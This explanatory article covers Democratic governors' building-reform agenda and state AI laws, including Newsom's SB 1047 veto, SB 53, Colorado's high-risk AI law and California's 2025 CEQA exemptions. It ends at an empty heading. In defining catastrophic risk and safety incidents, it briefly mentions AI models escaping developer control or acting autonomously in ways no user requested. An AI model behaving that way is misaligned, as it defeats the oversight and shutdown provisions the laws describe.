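# Democratic governors, building reform and the regulation of advanced AI

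## What the abundance agenda is, and how a governor shapes AI law

The abundance agenda is the view that government should make it faster and cheaper to build housing, energy and infrastructure, mainly by removing procedural obstacles. The debate over it is mostly among Democrats, about places that Democrats run. Since 2024, several governors who accept some or all of the agenda have also had to decide how strictly to regulate artificial intelligence: Gavin Newsom in California, Jared Polis in Colorado, Kathy Hochul in New York, JB Pritzker in Illinois, Ned Lamont in Connecticut and Josh Shapiro in Pennsylvania. A governor who blames procedure for the housing shortage may be wary of new procedure for AI companies, but need not be. Newsom has vetoed one major AI safety bill and signed another.

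### The abundance agenda

The agenda's main text is *Abundance* (2025), by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. It argues that "we need to build and invent more of what we need", and that one obstacle is laws that once solved a real problem. After the Second World War, American builders put up housing and infrastructure quickly but polluted the air and water. Lawmakers responded with environmental statutes that now hold up clean energy projects. In California, the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970 (CEQA) requires agencies to study and disclose a project's environmental effects before approving it. Opponents have routinely used it to stall development, including affordable housing, according to The Week's *The 'abundance' agenda*. Democrats meanwhile focused on helping people pay for things, through housing vouchers and insurance subsidies, which pushes prices up where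 supply cannot grow. Klein and Thompson note that the median American home cost 2.2 times the average annual income in 1950 and 6 times in 2020. The usual remedies are fewer permitting steps, looser zoning and fewer openings for lawsuits. The book's introduction says AI will shorten the working week but does not discuss how states should regulate the companies that make it.

Donald Trump's victory in 2024 made Democrats more receptive to the argument. The swing towards Trump was largest in Democratic states and cities, which people were already leaving. Klein and Thompson report that in 2023 California lost 342,000 more residents than it gained, New York 284,000 and Illinois 115,000. *Can the abundance movement save the Democrats?* (Bendavid, 2025) described a beaten party looking for an explanation of what had gone wrong. Governors had the agencies and budgets to act on one. Newsom gave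 copies of the book to the leaders of California's legislature. Hochul complained of "too damn many barriers" to housing, according to E&E News' *Environmental permitting changes bring the abundance agenda to housing in New York*. Pritzker offered housing proposals in 2026, which the American Planning Association's *The State of the 'States'* covers alongside Hochul's. Polis, Lamont and Shapiro belong to the working group behind the National Governors Association's *Governors Issue Bipartisan Energy Permitting Reform Priorities*. Shapiro avoids the word "abundance", but the movement's favorite example comes from Pennsylvania, where an emergency declaration in 2023 let crews reopen a collapsed stretch of Interstate 95 in 12 days, without the usual months of planning and review. By May 2026, building things fast had become the governors' standard pitch to voters, according to Aton's *Democratic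 governors have a new playbook* (2026). The party's left remains unconvinced. Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, told Bendavid that some of the barriers are rules most people like, such as those on worker safety and pollution.

### Two kinds of state AI law

State AI laws in these cases fall into two families with little in common beyond the technology. Frontier laws aim to prevent catastrophes and apply to the handful of companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. As enacted, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological,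 radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Frontier laws typically require developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they test for and limit such risks, and to send the state a safety incident report when something goes badly wrong. Some also require a third-party audit, in which an outside body checks whether the developer follows its own framework or the law.

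High-risk-system laws apply to a great many ordinary businesses. Colorado's law of 2024 is the main example. A high-risk AI system, in that law, is one that makes or substantially influences decisions on matters such as jobs, loans or housing. The harm in view is algorithmic discrimination: unlawful unequal treatment of, or impact on, a protected group that results from the use of an AI system. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, drew the contrast when Newsom signed SB 53. Most earlier AI bills had aimed at "deployers", the businesses that use AI tools on their customers, and SB 53 put its duties on the developers of the underlying models. (Colorado's 2024 law had duties for developers too, but for developers of high-risk systems, whatever the size of the model inside.)

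Suppose a San Francisco company that earned $2 billion last year trains a very large model. A software vendor uses that model to build a tenant-screening product, and a property manager in Denver uses the product to score rental applicants and reject those with low scores. California's frontier law covers the San Francisco company but not the property manager, who has never trained a model. Colorado's law, as Polis signed it in 2024, would have put duties on both the property manager and the vendor because the tool influences housing decisions, even if the scoring model were small enough to train on a laptop. If the tool rejected Black applicants at an unlawfully higher rate, that would be a matter for Colorado's law, and the harm would fall far short of California's definition of catastrophe. If someone used the underlying model to get expert help with a pathogen, that would be a matter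 for California's law rather than Colorado's.

States have taken on both subjects largely because Congress has not. A future act of Congress could therefore replace all of these statutes through federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

### Training compute and the revenue test

A frontier law needs a way to say which models count, and most legislators have settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The common legal threshold is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A single chip doing a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second would need about 3,200 years to get there. Twenty thousand of them, running flat out, would need about two months. Engineers often estimate the total in advance with a rule of thumb:

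training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. Training a model with a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens takes almost exactly 10^26 operations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the cost of a run that size at roughly $100 million at the time, and the cost of a run of 10^25 operations at roughly $10 million, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024). SB 53's count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer.

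Compute thresholds use the amount of computation used to train a model as a proxy for its danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal and technical survey, calls them imperfect but among the best options available for identifying models that need closer scrutiny. More compute has tended to mean more capability, and developers can work out before training whether a model will cross the threshold. But a fixed threshold can become outdated, so that a rule meant for a few exceptional systems ends up covering many. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations, the lower threshold in the European Union's AI Act, by the end of 2028. California's legislature anticipated this problem and directed the state's Department of Technology to reconsider the definitions every year, starting by January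 1, 2027.

SB 53's revenue test distinguishes giant companies from start-ups that have spent their investors' money on one enormous training run, which a compute threshold alone cannot do. Any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only a large frontier developer, whose annual revenue combined with its affiliates' exceeds $500 million, must also write, publish and follow a safety framework.

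The venture capital firm a16z would go further. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, it argued that a test based on compute or training cost will not separate small companies from large ones, because both are trying to build powerful models, while revenue shows which companies can bear the burden. Revenue does measure a company's ability to pay for compliance, but a model can be dangerous before it earns anything. California's legislators acknowledged this in the findings of SB 53, where they wrote that smaller companies' models may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary.

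### What a governor can do

Governors in all six states can veto bills. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house in five of the states and three fifths in Illinois. Legislators seldom try to override a governor of their own party, and California's legislature has not overridden a veto in more than forty years. A veto can also shape later legislation. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the 2024 frontier AI bill, he convened a group of experts, and a California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out that group's recommendations in a narrower form.

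New York governors can sign a bill on the condition that the legislature then passes agreed changes, known as a chapter amendment. The sponsors get their law, and the governor can renegotiate it after both houses have voted, when the alternative is a veto. Hochul did this with the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law.

A governor can also call legislators back for a special session. In Colorado, they may take up only the subjects listed in the governor's proclamation. Polis listed the state's AI law for the August 2025 session, and legislators postponed the law's effective date.

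Governors can issue executive orders without the legislature, but these orders direct state agencies and cannot by themselves put new duties on private companies. Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), for example, set deadlines for an agency to carry out AI laws he had just signed and ordered recommendations on several possible changes to state law, including a "kill switch" for frontier models. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, pointed out that this revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before. The order only asked experts to consider a kill switch, as CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), and requiring companies to build one would take a statute.

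The budget gives a governor more leverage, because the state must pass one. California's governor can attach policy to it through a budget trailer bill, which passes with the state budget, can take effect immediately and skips much of the usual committee process. Newsom got his 2025 exemptions from CEQA this way, in two bills. The governor's press release *Governor Newsom signs into law groundbreaking reforms to build more housing* (2025) presents them as part of "California's Abundance Agenda". In New York, the legislature can strike out or reduce items in the governor's spending bills but can't rewrite them, and Hochul won her changes to environmental review in the 2026 budget. Both states passed their frontier AI laws as ordinary bills, which gave sponsors and lobbyists more time to work on the text.

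Governors exert much of their influence even earlier, while a bill is still in the legislature. Sponsors who expect a veto will often give up the provisions that might provoke it, and a threat alone can kill a bill, as Lamont's did in Connecticut in 2024. Legislators narrowed SB 53 before passing it. Another California State Assembly committee analysis lists the changes, which include dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. It attributes them to "opposition concerns" but does not specify how much of that opposition came from industry and how much from the governor's office. This kind of bargaining leaves few written records, and accounts of it come mostly from reporters and participants.

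### Timeline

- May 2024: Connecticut's House declines to vote on an AI bill that Lamont has threatened to veto.
- May 17, 2024: Polis signs Colorado's law on high-risk AI systems.
- September 29, 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- June 30, 2025: Newsom signs AB 130 and SB 131, the budget trailer bills that exempt many housing and infrastructure projects from CEQA.
- August 28, 2025: Polis signs a bill delaying Colorado's AI law until June 30, 2026.
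- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 2025: Hochul signs the RAISE Act, subject to a chapter amendment.
- 2026: Polis signs a replacement for Colorado's AI law.
- 2026: Hochul signs a state budget that includes changes to environmental review.
- July 6, 2026: Pritzker signs the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the date given in ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).
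- September 2026: Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405, on outside verification and auditing of AI systems.
- September 18, 2026: Newsom issues Executive Order N-9-26.
- November 18, 2026: Newsom releases the recommendations he had ordered, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

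## California, 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047

SB 1047 would have been the country's first frontier AI law. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat who also writes housing bills, introduced it in February 2024. Meta, Google, OpenAI and some of the most senior California Democrats in Congress objected to it. It still passed both houses comfortably, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

### What the bill required

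In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the two compute thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have been adjusted only for inflation.

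SB 1047 covered harms similar to those in SB 53, but with a lower threshold for damage. It defined a "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". It also covered other harms of comparable gravity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

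A developer's duties began before training. The company had to protect the model against theft and misuse and write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. The company also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model it controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded and ran themselves.

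Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026 the developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the audit report, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Theft of the model's weights (its parameters), or a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, could count as an incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

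The attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model that took $200 million of computing power to train, that meant up to $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for each later one. A violation that caused no such harm or threat, such as skipping an audit, would not have carried this fine, but the attorney general could still have asked a court to order the company to comply. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with its rivals' protocols.

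The bill would also have required cloud companies to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut off those customers' machines. It would have protected employees from retaliation for telling the state about dangers. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the Government Operations Agency's rules, and a consortium would have planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

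### The case against the bill

OpenAI's objection was mostly about which government should act. OpenAI (2024) argued in a letter to Wiener on August 21 that federal agencies should handle weapons risks because they have the expertise to judge them, and that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. It suggested that states write targeted policies on problems such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and help to build data centers and power plants. OpenAI was in effect steering states away from laws on frontier AI and towards part of the building agenda and laws like the one Colorado had passed in May.

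Meta complained that the bill relied on standards that did not exist yet. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, also objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" in a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google sent Wiener a letter of concern as well, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

Critics repeatedly objected that the bill would discourage open-source AI. Some companies, including Meta, publish the weights of their models so that anyone can download and modify them. Start-ups that build on these free models feared that developers would stop releasing them if the law held the original developer responsible for what others did later. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, called the proposal "troubling" in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety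 Bill*. The worry had a real basis in the bill's text, which required a developer to test how later modifications might make its model dangerous and to take reasonable care to prevent the harm. Because nobody can recall weights once they are public, a cautious company might well have kept them private.

Some of the other attacks were weaker. Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. An early version of the bill did require developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* pointed out that perjury in California requires a willful false statement, so an honest mistake would not be enough. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms "entirely theoretical". Nobody had yet used such a model to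 cause mass casualties, but the bill was meant to prevent the first case. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), also known as a16z, told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken the country's lead in technology.

The most detailed criticism from an elected official came from Zoe Lofgren, who represents a San Francisco Bay Area district and is the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In an August 7 letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that there were no standardized tests for whether a model could cause a critical harm. She thought the bill neglected existing harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes. She also warned that no entrepreneur would build on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. This last objection is weaker than it seems, because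 an entrepreneur who rents access to a model on the developer's servers already depends on the developer to keep it running, and the shutdown rule did not apply to copies that the entrepreneur controlled.

Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Politico had suggested a private motive, since Wiener might one day run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress, but Pelosi told KQED that her position had nothing to do with elections. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reported that eight House Democrats from California wrote to Newsom in mid-August urging him to veto the bill. Their letter mattered more than one from Republicans would have, because Democrats held every statewide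 office in California.

### The August amendments and Anthropic's position

Wiener had already amended the bill several times, and in August he changed it substantially. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors (outside groups that helped draft and promote it), listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener removed the threat of perjury and limited civil penalties against developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. He replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. He also dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division.

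A few of the changes made the bill stricter. Developers would now have to publish their protocols and audit reports instead of sending them only to the regulator. The versions of the bill collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) also show that the first compulsory audits were moved up from 2028 to 2026.

Many of the August changes answered requests from Anthropic, whose position reporters and politicians watched closely because it was a frontier developer that took catastrophic risk seriously. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as it stood, but would if the legislature made all of its proposed changes. It wanted the state to require a published protocol without dictating the contents, and to hold a company liable if a catastrophe happened and a poor protocol had contributed to it. Wiener took some of the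 requests and refused others:

| Anthropic's request in July | The final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but moved some of its powers to the Government Operations Agency |
| Restrict enforcement before any harm occurs | Restricted fines, but let the attorney general seek court orders |
| Weigh the quality of a company's protocol when judging reasonable care | Adopted |
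| Drop a rule on uniform prices for computing and models | Dropped |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept the 72-hour deadline |
| Drop whistleblower rules that cover contractors | Narrowed them |

In a letter to Newsom dated August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the new version as about halfway between the original bill and the one it had asked for. It believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". It listed the bill's advantages and its own remaining worries, which were mainly about how the agency would regulate auditors and how freely the attorney general might use injunctions. Anthropic had moved from conditional opposition to a hedged favorable judgment, but it did not endorse the bill or ask Newsom to sign it. It also said that companies like itself could probably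 manage the burden, which counts against the claim that no frontier developer could operate under the bill.

The amendments did not win over the bill's opponents in Congress. On August 19, in another letter released by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren and Representative Anna Eshoo welcomed the added flexibility but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

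### Supporters, votes and polls

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI, wrote to Newsom and legislative leaders to support the bill, together with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called the bill "the bare minimum" for effective regulation and noted that it required no license. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, also supported it. The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group.

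The Senate had first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version on August 28 by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to it the next day by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The summer's campaign had increased opposition in the Senate. The final Senate vote was still large enough to override a veto, but the Assembly's was six short of the 54 needed.

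Support for the bill varied across polls, depending on who wrote the questions. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found 59% of California voters in support in July and about 20% opposed. One question in the institute's *AIPI SB1047 California Poll Topline* (2024) summarized the arguments on both sides, including supporters' warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The institute's later surveys put support at 65% and then 70%. David Binder Research found 77% support among likely California voters, which rose to 82% when pollsters described the bill's main provisions, according to the firm's memo. In a national YouGov survey of registered voters, 80% wanted Newsom to sign, according to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The group co-sponsored the bill and paid for the poll.

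By contrast, the *August 2024 Statewide Survey Polling Memo* (2024) reported that 28% of California's likely voters supported the bill and 46% opposed it, after the pollsters told them that "burdensome regulations like SB 1047" might push companies and jobs out of the state. Wiener called it a manipulative push poll, meaning a survey designed to sway the people who answer it, and The American Prospect criticized Politico's newsletter for how it treated the results.

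The most useful poll is the one the AI Policy Institute wrote with Dean Ball, a George Mason University researcher who was skeptical of regulating AI. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported that more than six in ten voters supported the bill. Most Californians probably liked the idea when someone described it fairly. It is much less clear that many of them had heard of it beforehand, or would have held a veto against Newsom.

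### The veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's design but agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that companies must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. He also rejected the view that states should not regulate risks to national security, which had been OpenAI's main argument and which Lofgren repeated when she welcomed the veto.

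Newsom objected first to the bill's use of computing power and cost to decide which models to regulate. Smaller, specialized models, he wrote, "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put that sentence in bold in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* and told readers to read it again. Senator Scott Wiener complained in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that Newsom faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

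Newsom was right that SB 1047 missed smaller models. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered the compute threshold but not the $100 million floor, so a cheaper but dangerous model would have escaped the main duties until the legislature changed the law. But that was a reason to extend the bill or pass another, not to leave the largest models unregulated. Extending it to small models would also have burdened the start-ups whose interests its opponents claimed to defend. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also starts at 10^26 operations.

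Newsom also claimed that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people "a false sense of security" about how well the state had AI under control. He offered no evidence that people would react this way. Wiener replied that the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", and that voluntary promises rarely work out well for the public. The bill would also have offered some protection against complacency by requiring each developer to tell the attorney general every year how likely its own protocol was to prove insufficient. Any safety law that covers only part of a problem, including the narrower one Newsom signed in 2025, could mislead someone about the rest. I don't think this argument adds anything to the complaint about small models.

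Newsom's third complaint was that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He said it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large model. Opponents had made this argument all summer. Fortune (2024) reported their view that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Mowshowitz answered that a state cannot enforce limits on use against every user, let alone against the systems, so safety has to begin with how a company develops the model.

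On the harms this bill covered, Mowshowitz had the better argument. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask the same general-purpose chatbot that other people use to write emails, without declaring a high-risk use. Newsom's test suits tenant-screening or hiring tools, where the harm depends on the setting, and it fits Colorado's law better than it fits any frontier law. His point about cost is sounder. A large model with no dangerous abilities would have passed the bill's risk test easily, but its developer would still have had to pay for the protocol, the audit and the annual statement.

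Newsom's last objection concerned evidence. He wanted a solution "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Lofgren, the bill's leading critic in Congress, had made much the same demand in August. Her letter and his veto message both contain the phrase "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", though this does not prove that his staff borrowed from her.

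Wiener called Newsom's charge that the bill lacked evidence "patently absurd", because leading AI experts had helped to craft it, but their reputations are not evidence about what future models will do. Anthropic had given a better answer in its August letter. It wrote that its work with biodefense and cybersecurity experts pointed to serious misuse within perhaps one to three years, and that a state could cope with the uncertainty by requiring companies to have a safety process without prescribing its contents. Much of SB 1047 took this approach, since each developer would have written its own protocol. The test records, audits and incident reports required by the bill would also have supplied some of the evidence that Newsom said was missing.

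His objection holds against the parts of the bill that needed mature standards, such as binding rules for auditors. It is weak against the disclosure requirements, and the expert group he set up went on to recommend similar ones.

Wiener also complained about the timing, saying he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry" for the veto. Newsom did begin his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about curtailing innovation. But he rejected the industry's request to leave AI regulation to the federal government. He did not compare the bill to the permitting rules and environmental reviews that he began cutting the next year.

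### What Newsom did instead

Newsom wrote that he had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days, each aimed at "specific, known risks". One of them, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Another, AB 2602, protects performers from contracts that allow digital replicas of them without clear terms. These laws deal with harms already visible in 2024, and none requires a frontier developer to test for catastrophic risks.

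*California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* (Crouse, 2024) reported that the governor's office announced other measures along with the veto. The most consequential was a group of experts to advise the state on frontier AI. Its members included Fei-Fei Li, who had called Wiener's proposal troubling, according to *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*. Wiener said he looked forward to working with the group.

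## California, 2025: Newsom signs exemptions from environmental review

Nine months after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed two budget trailer bills, AB 130 and SB 131, that exempt many apartment projects and a long list of other developments from CEQA. CalMatters (2025) called SB 131 one of the most substantial rollbacks of the environmental law in decades. Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047, wrote one of the earlier bills behind the package and defended the result in the Senate.

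### How a CEQA review works

CEQA applies when a public agency is about to approve a project or build one itself. For housing, the agency is usually a city or county. Its staff first decide whether the project is exempt. If it isn't, they prepare an initial study of whether the project might significantly harm the environment. A project that would do no significant harm gets a short document called a negative declaration. A project that might do such harm, and that the developer cannot fix with a few changes, needs a full environmental impact report, which covers effects such as traffic, noise and air pollution and compares the project with alternatives. The work takes at least several months, and often two years or more for a complicated project, according to Streetsblog California's *Governor Signs Major Changes to CEQA to Cheers from YIMBYs*. (YIMBYs, from "yes in my backyard", are campaigners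 for more housing.)

Private lawsuits are the main way of enforcing CEQA, and almost anyone who objected before the approval can bring one. CEB's *From Environmental Review to Threshold Fights* (2026), a guide for California lawyers, lists neighbors and business competitors among the people who have used the law to delay projects. Challengers sue the agency that approved the project, which then has 60 days to assemble the record, meaning the documents the judge will read. Courts can extend that deadline repeatedly. If the judge finds the review inadequate, the agency may have to cancel its approval and redo part of the work. While the case continues, the developer keeps paying for the land, and lenders hesitate to finance a building that may lose its permit. A challenger with a weak case can therefore stop a project if the delay lasts until the developer runs out of money.

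A legal challenge meant to preserve a parking lot blocked a food bank in Alameda, on San Francisco Bay, according to Streetsblog California. Supporters of the 2025 laws used cases like this to argue that CEQA had strayed from its purpose. But Gabriel Tolson of the Planning and Conservation League, an environmental group, told legislators that reviews of factories had led to air filters, safer chemicals and money for local emergency crews, CalMatters reported.

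### What the two laws changed

AB 130's main provision exempts infill housing, which means housing on vacant or underused land inside an already developed area. Older infill exemptions stopped at 5 or 8 acres, according to Cox Castle's *Governor signs bill enacting an important new CEQA exemption*, and the new one goes up to 20. The current text, in Counsel Stack's *§ 21080.66*, sets these conditions:

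| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Site size | No more than 20 acres, or 4 acres for "builder's remedy" projects, which can override local zoning in cities without an approved housing plan |
| Location | Inside a city's limits or a census-defined urban area |
| Earlier use | An earlier urban use on the site, or urban uses around most of it |
| Density | At least half the density that state law sets for lower-income housing sites |
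| Local rules | Consistent with the zoning and general plan, or with one of them if they conflict |
| Exclusions | Environmentally sensitive or hazardous sites, demolition of registered historic buildings, and hotels |
| Wages | Prevailing wages (the standard local rate for each trade) if all the homes are for lower-income households; special labor standards for buildings over 85 feet and some larger San Francisco projects |

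The density rule requires about 10 to 15 homes an acre in most urban and suburban areas, according to CEQA Developments, a law firm's blog. That rules out large houses on large lots but allows townhouses. The exemption does not require any of the homes to be affordable. But developers must check the site for contamination and clean up what they find, and homes within 500 feet of a freeway need filtered air and can't have balconies facing it.

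If a housing project misses an exemption by only one condition, SB 131 limits the agency's review to the environmental effects caused by that failure and lets it leave out alternatives to the project. This "near-miss" rule does not cover most projects on protected land.

*SB 131* (2025) also exempts projects other than ordinary housing, including farmworker housing, some water and sewer works, wildfire prevention, broadband lines along roads, certain parks and trails, day care centers outside residential areas, and health clinics under 50,000 square feet. It exempts food banks only on land zoned exclusively for industry, so it might not have covered the one in Alameda. Cities no longer need a CEQA review to rezone land as their approved housing plans require. The most disputed exemption covers "advanced manufacturing" on land zoned exclusively for industry.

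Another part of SB 131 shrinks the court record. Agencies previously had to hand over internal emails and staff notes about a project. They can now generally leave out emails that never reached the final decision-makers or a supervising official, unless the project includes a large warehouse or oil and gas infrastructure. This saves agencies time but deprives challengers of messages in which staff may have admitted doubts about the review. The change limits the evidence but not the right to sue, so Streetsblog California went a little too far in concluding that the law made it harder to file a CEQA suit against any project.

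Wiener's original bill would have gone further by abolishing the "fair argument" standard. Under this standard, where a city has issued only a negative declaration, a challenger can win by presenting substantial evidence that the project may do significant harm, even if the city has better evidence that it won't. The final law kept the standard, as CEQA Developments noted with regret.

### An apartment project before and after

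Suppose a developer wants to replace a closed shopping mall on ten acres in Los Angeles County with 400 apartments in five-story buildings. The zoning allows it. The developer has borrowed $30 million at 8% to buy the land, so interest costs $200,000 a month.

Before July 2025, the site was too big for the older infill exemptions. The city would probably have prepared an environmental impact report, and a neighbor worried about traffic could then have sued, claiming the report undercounted car trips. If the report took 18 months and the lawsuit another 18, the developer would have paid $7.2 million in interest, or $18,000 per apartment, before starting to build. A developer who expected this might well have offered the neighbor a settlement or dropped the project.

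Under AB 130 the mall counts as a previous urban use, and 40 homes an acre is far above the minimum. The buildings are under 85 feet and include market-rate homes, so the law's special wage rules do not apply. Once the application is complete, the city has 14 days to notify Native American tribes with ties to the site, and the tribes then have 60 days to ask for a consultation. *CEQA Reform is Here*, by the law firm Nossaman, puts the deadline for a decision at 104 days, or 164 if there is a consultation. Interest over 104 days comes to about $700,000, less than $2,000 per apartment.

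The neighbor can still sue, but must now argue that the project doesn't qualify for the exemption. Traffic is no longer a reason to overturn the approval. Nossaman also points out that the exemption has no exception for "unusual circumstances", which had given challengers a way around some older exemptions. The city needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree that the plans fit the zoning.

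If the mall contained a registered historic theater that the developer wanted to demolish, the project would fail one condition, and the city would study only the loss of the theater. A 22-acre site would be harder because the city would have to work out which effects came solely from the two extra acres, and the law doesn't explain how. Matthew Baker of the Planning and Conservation League told CalMatters that the near-miss provisions were "extremely legally confusing". CEQA Developments, which welcomed the law, also said "single condition" needed clarifying.

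### How Newsom got the bills through

Newsom had tried to change CEQA through the budget in 2023, but legislators rejected the attempt, according to CalMatters. In June 2025 he told them he would not approve the state's $321 billion spending plan without the changes. Under the budget act they passed that month, the plan would be "inoperative and repealed" if the CEQA changes were not final by midnight on June 30. Legislators who disliked the factory exemption could not vote against it without putting the whole budget at risk, including money for schools and health care.

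Newsom built the policy on existing bills. Budget committees introduce trailer bills, so neither AB 130 nor SB 131 carries a legislator's name, but Newsom credited AB 609, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, and SB 607, by Wiener. AB 609 supplied the infill exemption, and SB 607 was the starting point for SB 131. Each bill had already passed one house. By moving their contents into the budget, Newsom avoided committee hearings in the other house, where opponents could have demanded amendments.

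The Planning Report (2025) complained that senators had little time to read SB 131 before the vote on June 30. Roger Niello, a Republican, said at the hearing that the threat to void the budget "profoundly disturbs and offends me". Wiener answered that the governor and the leaders of both houses had all agreed to the package. "We don't have a dictatorship," he said. The bill passed the Senate 33 to 1 and the Assembly 50 to 3. These margins overstate support for the bill, because several senators who had raised concerns and more than two dozen Assembly members did not vote.

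Newsom defended the maneuver by saying that the ordinary process had failed for a generation, which fairly describes earlier attempts to rewrite CEQA. But legislators moved so quickly that they agreed to the factory exemption first and spent the next year arguing about what it covered.

### The objections

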